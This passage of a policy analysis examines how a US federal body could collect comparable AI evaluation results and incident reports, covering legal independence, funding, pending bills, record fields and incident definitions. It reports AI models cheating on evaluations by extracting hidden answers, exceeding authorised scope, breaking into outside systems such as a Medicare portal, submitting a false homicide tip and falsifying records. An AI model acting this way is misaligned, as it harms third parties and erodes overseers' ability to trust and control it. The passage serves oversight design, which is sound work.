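A body that only gathers and reports facts has the best claim to the remaining exception, though no court has tested that claim. In 1935 the Court described the FTC's investigations for Congress as legislative work. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it held that an election commission partly chosen by congressional leaders could investigate and publish, because Congress could have given those tasks to one of its own committees. The commission could not, however, sue people to enforce the law. An AI body that wrote binding rules and fined developers would very likely exercise executive power, and even issuing compulsory questionnaires might count as doing so.

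Congress could instead place the body in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him or her. But the body could not penalise developers itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. It would have to ask the Justice Department to sue a developer that refused to answer, and a president who disliked the body could tell the department not to.

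For a body inside the executive branch, drafters have only weaker tools. They can require professional qualifications, name a career deputy as the stand-in, and set publication dates in advance so that any delay is obvious. They can also require the president to give Congress reasons before a dismissal, though that may not achieve much. The law required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving either. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

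### Money and staff

The testing centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI in the bills, CAISSI since its latest renaming) has none of these protections and little money. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) put its appropriation at $15 million in June, but América TeVé later reported $10 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits the centre with rigorous evaluations but calls its funding precarious. It also says the offices of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are reportedly crumbling.

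The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would authorise $100 million a year and let the centre pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows. The authorisation covers only fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Even in those years, Congress would still have to approve the money annually.

A levy on developers would be steadier, and they could easily afford it. The FRONTIER Act defines very large developers as those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If five of them split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.6 percent of that annual minimum. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve rather than the yearly budget. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request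 a payment, and Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A statute that sets the levy by formula and makes collection automatic can prevent the first problem, but a later Congress could still change the formula.

### The American proposals

The least ambitious option is to write CAISI into law as it stands. Two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsor the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards and performance benchmarks. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June House draft borrows the bill's text, under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director. Writing the centre into law would make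 it harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse to cooperate with it.

Three newer proposals go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two measures that emerged by early December: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

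The bills differ in who runs the tests and what follows from them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release and have independent verification organisations, private firms that assess developers, do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such firms and sets no binding federal safety standards.

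Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold. Developers that do not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day and barred from deployment, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. The programme is partly a way to design its successor, as Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include a new agency, according to MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

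The table also includes two private forms. Its column on tenure applies *Slaughter* to the public ones.

| Proposal | Host | Funding | Head's tenure | Power to compel data | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI written into law | Commerce | Yearly appropriations | Director serves under the Commerce Secretary | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New office in Commerce | Appropriations, unless the final text adds a levy | President can dismiss at will | Yes | Yes |
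| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce, through CAISI | Appropriations, unless the final text adds a levy | Officials answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss | Yes, with evaluators on site | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Appropriations, unless the final text adds a levy | President can dismiss at will | Yes | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Appropriations | Programme answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss | Yes, above a compute threshold | Yes, for developers that do not comply |
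| Body modelled on FINRA | Private, under a federal agency | Industry fees | Its board decides | Yes, if membership is compulsory | Only if the law makes its approval a condition of release |
| Licensed private verifiers | Several private firms | Developers' payments | Government can withdraw a firm's licence | Only through rights that a statute grants | No, they report to the government |

None of the public options would give the collector a protected head. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it may be reluctant to publish figures that embarrass American companies. The Energy Department has less of that conflict, and its national laboratories can handle classified tests. The choice of department probably matters less than the collector's powers within it, and any of these bills could include the EIA's two freedoms in a short paragraph.

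Support from both parties may matter more. Large majorities of both parties voted for the law that founded the EIA. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the law that founded the OFR, and Republicans later tried repeatedly to cut or abolish the office. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to seek Republican votes even where Democrats could manage without them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passed. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who said when the outline came out that it ["brings in an outside set of eyes"](#) to check companies' work.

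### An industry-funded body, or private verifiers

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to vet frontier models. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join it to deal with the public, and their fees fund it. It has no subpoena power, but a broker who ignores its request for documents can lose the right to work in the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

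An AI version could hire quickly, pay market salaries and keep operating during a government shutdown. The president would not appoint its board, so it might avoid some of the effects of *Slaughter*. But courts require the government to supervise such bodies closely. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Commission could review the decision. An AI version would need a similar federal supervisor, whom the president could presumably dismiss.

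The larger difficulty is that a frontier AI body might have only five or six major members, each paying a large share of its budget and employing many of the people qualified to run it. FINRA has thousands of member brokers, so no single firm funds or controls it. A public levy would raise the same money without giving the companies that pay it seats on the board.

Private verifiers would divide the work among competing firms. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues against simply having Congress pay CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet. It says licensing verifiers would draw investment and talent into a field that now consists of a few small organisations with whatever access they can negotiate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead treats the lack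 of adequate tests as a problem for such plans, arguing that a federal blueprint published by OpenAI calls for evaluations, comparable reports and audits whose methods nobody has yet developed.

Verifiers may well speed up that research. But if each firm develops its own methods, their results will not form a statistical series, so a public body would still have to set a common format and keep the records. The two designs are compatible if the law specifies whether the verifiers or the public body holds the data.

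### Whether the collector should also enforce

The argument for separating data collection from enforcement is that people report more openly to someone who cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration learned this in 1975, when it opened a scheme for pilots to report safety problems. Pilots distrusted the scheme because the same agency could suspend their licences, and within a year NASA was running it instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also depends on goodwill, since most businesses that answer its surveys do so voluntarily.

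The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would do the opposite by requiring developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This gives them a strong reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly. The bill already excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

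Those who want one body to do both jobs reply that data changes little without consequences. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Schiff's argument that a company that is careful on its own puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. If he is right, a company may report a danger honestly and still press on because its rivals will. The OFR shows another risk, since it can warn other regulators about what it finds but cannot make them act.

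The comparison with pilots is also limited because a pilot who reports a mistake is often the only person who knows about it, while many employees at an AI company may know. Logs also record much of what happened, so an inspector with access to the employees and logs can discover what the company left out. The SAFE AI Act's on-site evaluators would depend less on a developer's candour about test results, because they would run the tests themselves. They would depend on it more for incidents, because nobody can watch every agent and an engineer may hesitate to mention a strange log to an evaluator whose agency can halt the project.

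One workable approach is to separate penalties for failing to report from penalties for what a report reveals. The collecting body would impose the first kind, because without them the duty to report would be optional. A different agency, with its own power to investigate, would impose the second kind, but could not use a prompt and honest report as the sole basis for a fine. The collecting body would still have to pass on evidence of serious and immediate danger, since no legislature would accept an official who knew of an imminent attack and kept quiet. The limit on fines need not apply to emergency orders to stop a dangerous model, because these protect the public no matter who reported the danger.

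This arrangement requires two agencies with separate staffs, and a warning can get lost between them. But it should make companies less reluctant to report, and it gives the data-collecting body a somewhat better claim to independence under *Slaughter*, especially if courts rather than the body itself impose the penalties for failing to report.

### Whether the law should expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The case for one is unusually strong in AI because nobody drafting a law in 2026 knows which companies, models or dangers will matter in 2033. Agencies also seldom propose their own abolition, and a deadline forces Congress to reconsider a design that may have been wrong from the start. It can also win votes from members who fear a permanent bureaucracy. Saxena reports that the June House draft put a three-year sunset on its most contested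 provision, the override of state laws on model development.

One argument against a sunset clause is that opponents can end the body just by delaying its renewal. Two federal security measures have lapsed without losing a vote on their merits. A programme that required high-risk chemical plants to report their holdings and accept security inspections lapsed in July 2023. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator's objection stopped a quick vote in the Senate, and Congress had still not restored it two years later. A law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown.

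A short sunset would also give Congress little evidence for deciding whether to renew the body. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, so with a three-year sunset the renewal debate would begin with barely a year of data. The agency would also have to persuade specialists to leave well-paid jobs even though it might soon close.

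Congress can get most of the benefit of an expiry date by applying it to the body's data requests instead of the body itself. Each request would end after a few years unless the body justified it again, and an outside panel would review the whole body every five years and report to Congress. Obsolete requests would then lapse by default, while abolishing the body would take a new law.

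## Collecting evaluation results that can be compared

Many of the body's requests will be for test results, which usually arrive as a single number that cannot support a comparison on its own. Researchers have published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 percent for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the software that gives a model its tasks and scores its answers. Suppose a rival developer reported 55 percent. An official who had only the higher LLaMA score would rank LLaMA first, even if the rival had used the harness that gave LLaMA 48.8.

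Published results rarely include enough detail to catch such a mistake. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 of them for the few settings needed to rerun each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 17 percent of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Some of the gaps may come from the method, since the data came largely from leaderboards and contributed files, and a developer may have given a setting somewhere else. But the missing detail probably matters, because where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups.

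### One model, several scores

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched as its flagship model the following month. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

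METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

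The body should keep all of these figures. The lowest, 11.3 hours, estimates what Sol achieves within the rules, but it may understate Sol's ability because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Someone worried about cyberattacks may even want the measurement to include skill at breaking a test's defences. If the record contains the number of cheating attempts and the tasks on which they occurred, analysts can calculate whichever figure they need.

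The second case concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently a model solves the games compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

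| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, so readers can't work out the harness's effect from those scores alone. The harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

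OpenAI had already complained about the harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official version discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get, while ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

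Reports can omit these labels, though. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was still eight times Sol's, so the reports were right that Astra scored higher but overstated the gap.

### The fields of the record

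The record must first identify the exact model. Reuel and colleagues found single models listed under several names, and a developer can also change a model without renaming it. A digital fingerprint of the model file would identify the version the developer tested. The record also needs the stage of training, because a half-trained model may score poorly on a test that the finished one passes. It should also name the service that ran the model, since identical weights can produce different answers on different services. Batzner and colleagues found the service missing or marked unknown in 98 percent of the results they collected.

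Testing a model with its safeguards off estimates what it could do for someone who stole it or got round its protections, while testing it with them on estimates what an ordinary customer could get from it. Published results can easily leave unclear which condition applied, as in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The announcement reports a new test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did, but the wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without them. If Astra had safeguards on, the comparison doesn't separate improvements in the model from the effect of the safeguards.

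**Tools and surrounding software.** The Astra case shows how much these can matter. Batzner and colleagues tested two versions of Claude Opus with each of two agent programs on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of agents. Switching programs raised accuracy substantially for one version and lowered it for the other, so no standard correction would remove the effect. The record should therefore include the program, its version and its settings, along with the tools and internet access available to the model. It should also include the task instructions, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

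**Elicitation** is the effort to draw out a model's capability. A low score can mean that the model is weak or, as with OpenAI's tripled score, that nobody tried hard enough. The form should record how many hours staff spent improving prompts and software, whether they gave the model extra training, and whether they practised on the test's own tasks.

The form should ask for the reasoning setting, the compute limit on each attempt and the average compute used. Officials cannot safely fill in missing values by assuming that more reasoning always helps, because Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. The number of attempts matters just as much. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent try has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker can often try again, so a single-attempt score may understate the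 risk.

**Scoring.** Even a familiar measure can be calculated in several ways. For the same Llama-2-7B predictions, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of 5.47 when they averaged over tokens and 8.79 when they averaged over words. For cheating, the record needs the definition, the detection method, the number of cases, how the tester counted them, and a range of uncertainty, which is worked out for an example in the next part.

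The record should state who ran the test, because a developer, a paid contractor and a public agency have different incentives. It should also disclose who could stop publication. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

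**All the runs.** Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market in which a developer's published score is always its best so far, as a model of how companies report. The habit inflates results without anybody lying. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It will pass 50 on average, but the best of five runs will average about 56. The form should ask for every run, including abandoned ones and the reason for stopping. (Deliberate selection is a matter for the section on distortion.)

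### A completed record

The following record is for an invented model, Heron 2, and an invented test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, version of May 4, 2026; fingerprint attached; run on the developer's own servers |
| Stage | Training complete; staff due to start using it on May 18; no public release yet |
| Test | 120 tasks that require breaking into software, version 3, full set |
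| Safeguards | Trained refusals active; filters on inputs and outputs off |
| Tools and software | Command line, no internet; agent program version 2.1; settings and instructions attached |
| Elicitation | 160 staff hours on prompts, using 30 separate practice tasks; no extra training |
| Compute per attempt | Highest reasoning setting; limit of 2 million tokens, average use 600,000 |
| Attempts | 5 per task, 600 in total |
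| Scoring rule | Pass if the model retrieves the hidden string without cheating; average over all attempts |
| Cheating | Software checked all 330 apparent passes and staff read 60; 30 involved cheating and count as failures |
| Result | 300 of 600 attempts, equivalent to 60 of 120 tasks, or 50% |
| Other ways of counting | Cheating as success, 55%; cheating attempts discarded, 52.6%; at least one honest pass in five attempts, 84 tasks, or 70% |
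| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 41% to 59% |
| Who ran it | The developer's safety team; nobody outside could block the result |
| All runs | 60, 57, 63, 58 and 62 tasks passed; one earlier run stopped by a server failure, logs attached |

The interval uses a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Let p be the share of tasks passed, n the number of tasks, and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The two ends are:

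(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 120, this becomes (0.516 ± 0.091) ÷ 1.032, or 41 to 59 percent. A rival model that scored 55 percent on the same test would not be clearly better. The calculation uses 120 tasks instead of 600 attempts because trying the same task five times gives little information about how the model would do on different tasks. If anything, this makes the interval a little too wide. The interval would be too narrow if many tasks were near copies of one another, so the form should also include a question about that.

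Wilson's formula is especially useful for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model may pass no tasks. Zero passes in 20 tasks gives an interval from 0 to 16 percent, so a score of zero does not rule out the capability. The formula only works for tasks that a model either passes or fails. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for efficiency, so its scores need a different calculation, based on how results vary between games.

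### Who should run the tests

The easiest option for the body is to collect results from tests that developers already run. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government registry that would record how developers tested each model and what they found, with little extra work and no compulsory standards. This approach can capture specialised tests unknown to the body, but comparisons between companies will be poor because each chooses its own tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers also include the underlying code and data. Officials could then rescore old results, although this can't make two different tests equivalent.

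Under the second option the body prescribes a test and developers run it, using the same tasks, harness and limits. The developers pay for the computing, while the body pays people to write and maintain the test. The results are comparable provided that everybody follows the instructions. The drawback is that developers see the tasks, which makes it easier to train for them. (The section on tests that stay valid deals with secret and rotating tasks.)

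The third option is for the body to run the test itself, roughly as the nonprofit ARC Prize already does. The twelve Astra runs in the table above, which cover one model on one test, cost about $359,000 at retail prices. The $10 million a year reported for the US government's testing centre would pay for about 28 such sets, with nothing left for salaries. To save money, ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, although every published Astra run cost more than that.

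Running the test requires access to the exact model, including unreleased versions and versions with safeguards off. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol and access to its raw reasoning, but the body would need the legal right of access discussed earlier. It would also need developers to promise not to keep the test tasks, as ARC Prize requires of companies whose models it tests.

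| Method | Cost to the body | Comparability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report their own tests | Low: staff to check and file records | Poor between companies; better for one company over time | Records and logs |
| Developers run a prescribed test | Moderate: writing and maintaining the test | Good, if all use the same harness and limits | None to the model, but developers must receive the tasks |
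| The body runs the test | High: computing, engineers and secure systems | Best, though for fewer tests and models | The exact model, sometimes unreleased or without safeguards |

The body should keep its own logs to the same standard it demands of companies, because government testers would make mistakes too. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers one by one with official records. On one test, the official records for a model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, but the rerun produced real answers. They could find the fault only because the original records included individual answers.

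A sensible body would use all three methods. It could collect developers' own results widely, prescribe a few tests for its statistical series, and spend its testing budget on a random sample of results and on those that look doubtful.

### When results should arrive

Most existing duties apply at release. Developers usually publish a system card describing their tests and safeguards when they release a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company is treating Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. These documents can be informative, but the company decides what to test and how much of the method to describe.

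The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make part of this practice mandatory. By the time of release, a developer would have to publish the results of each catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under its own safety framework. The bill calls for a machine-readable format and lets officials prescribe formats, so they could probably require most of the fields above without a new law. But it does not list those fields or name any test. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments at release. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but McKernon and colleagues point out that it does not specify which standards to use.

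Collecting evaluation results at release is too late for some purposes. A duty that began at release would not have covered the unreleased research models that attacked Hugging Face. The quarterly reports on internal use in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act help, but they contain summaries and can arrive late. A summary written in July may describe a model that staff have used since April.

The body could therefore ask for a short return at milestones during training. If the first fell at 10^25 operations and each later one at four times the previous level, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would produce three returns. That is a manageable number, but the scores would need careful interpretation. An unfinished model has usually not had the training that makes it follow instructions, so it may look weaker than it is. Milestone returns are therefore more useful for spotting a sudden rise in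 scores than for declaring a model safe. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers describe current and planned training runs, and that only governments receive this information.

Developers should file a fuller return before staff, or agents working for them, start using the model widely inside the company. They should file another at least a few days before public release, so that officials can read it and alert other agencies. Any change that could affect the results, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, would require an update. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers also confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which would catch changes that nobody thought important at the time.

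### Whether a standard form would freeze the science

Some researchers may object that AI testing is too immature for official forms, and that if a law fixes the wrong measures, companies will report those and neglect better ones. McKernon and colleagues call the science of evaluation nascent and warn of "safety-washing", in which a model passes a test that is not sensitive enough and the public concludes that the model is safe.

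The immaturity of AI evaluations is a good argument against prescribing many tests, but a much weaker one against asking for the conditions of each test. A new test has a model version, a scoring rule and a number of attempts, just as an old one does. Immaturity even strengthens the case for recording these conditions, because if researchers later find that a harness was faulty, they can identify the affected results only if they know which harness each tester used.

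Batzner and colleagues have shown that a common format can remain flexible. Theirs already holds results from 31 formats. It accepts incomplete records, marks what is missing, and allows later versions to add fields without rewriting old entries. Software automatically converts the logs of three widely used testing programs, which should limit the paperwork. The format is still poorly suited to some newer kinds of test, including those in which many agents work together. That is a serious gap after an incident in which hundreds of agents cooperated. An official form would need room for a written description where no suitable field exists.

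Fields can also become outdated. Temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, is one of the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Some reasoning models no longer let users set it, so a form should distinguish "does not apply" from "not recorded". The statute should require developers to report their test conditions but leave the list of fields to the body's rules, which officials can change more quickly.

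## Collecting incident and near-miss reports

Developers schedule evaluations, but incidents come without warning, so a company has to notice one before it can report it. The company then has to decide whether the law covers the event, send a first notice and add details as they emerge. The collecting body sorts the reports by urgency, looks for causes and warns other companies. Each step can fail or take too long, so the report should record the date of each.

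### Noticing that something happened

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The company found them by reviewing old transcripts, roughly 141,000 according to SecurityWeek. The review missed a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, unnoticed for at least six months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

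Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and logins. Participants in a May 2026 government workshop warned that these tools can miss changes in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The affected organisation may not notice either. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that when an Anthropic model sent the police a false murder tip in July, their website flagged it as spam and never forwarded it for vetting. The police learned that a model had written it only when Anthropic told them.

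The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that companies should assume incidents are inevitable and strengthen detection as well as prevention. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations to keep logs where an agent cannot reach them and to treat the agent's account as a claim rather than evidence. METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records supports this advice.

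Each report should record when the event began, when it was detected, and whether a monitoring tool, an employee or an outsider detected it. It should also give the amount of activity the company searched, because a count of three incidents is much more useful when readers know it came from 141,000 transcripts.

### Deciding whether the event is reportable

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. This can count even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception shows a materially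 higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps these four kinds of incident but drops the requirement that theft of weights or loss of control result in death or injury. Many more events would therefore be reportable.

Federal guidance published in October 2026 starts from the model's conduct instead of the harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued jointly by the American standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by its operator. The actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented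 a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its data, a control incident originates with the AI system, so an agent can cause one by making an unauthorised payment, without hacking anything.

Under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

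| Law, bill or guidance | What counts | Deadline for first notice | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above, with death or injury required for two of them | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | No |
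| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | Only patterns connected with a serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The four kinds above, without the death-or-injury condition | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
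| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days after discovery | Depends on the Commerce Department's thresholds |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents | None, because it is voluntary | Yes |

### The definitions applied to real cases

Two incidents show how much the wording matters. An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. CNA calls the Medicare break-in the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website, and OpenAI apologised for it in September.

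SB 53 would almost certainly not cover the stray visa form or the breach of health data. Neither involved stolen model weights, and incidents like these don't normally cause bodily injury. A break-in at a national health service could do great damage and still fall far short of $1 billion.

Whether the FRONTIER Act covers either case depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control". Officials could say that OpenAI lost control of an agent that entered a government system without permission. OpenAI could reply that it was able to switch the agent off at any time. The visa case is a weaker example of loss of control because the model did roughly what it was asked to do, but on the wrong website.

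The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits the Medicare case better than anything in the American laws. But the AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, so they might not cover an agent built on an unreleased model. The Act's fundamental rights category refers to EU law, which protects few Australian patients. Neither the Act nor the Code would cover the visa forms.

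The Medicare break-in is a control incident under the federal guidance if, as seems clear, nobody told the agent to do it. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like one too, though it is unclear whether 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed are "significant".

The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. So the model broke no explicit rule, although the guidance also covers "implicit" policies. Sending false evidence to homicide detectives surely breaks one, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue the point. Haiku is also one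 of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training took less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not apply to it, no matter how serious the result.

TechRadar criticises another limit in the guidance, which treats an agent's actions as instructed, and so outside the definition, when the agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a webpage. Investigators do need to know whether someone attacked the model, but the victim suffers the same harm either way, and the company may not know the answer in the first days.

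A collecting body could therefore define an incident as an AI system acting on a system, account or person outside its permitted scope, or getting round a control, since a company can check this quickly. It would keep separate categories for injury, other serious harm and stolen weights. Companies would record the extent of harm and whether an attacker was involved, but neither would determine whether an incident was reportable. The body would receive some trivial reports, which it can set aside in seconds, whereas it can do nothing about serious cases that companies lawfully withhold.

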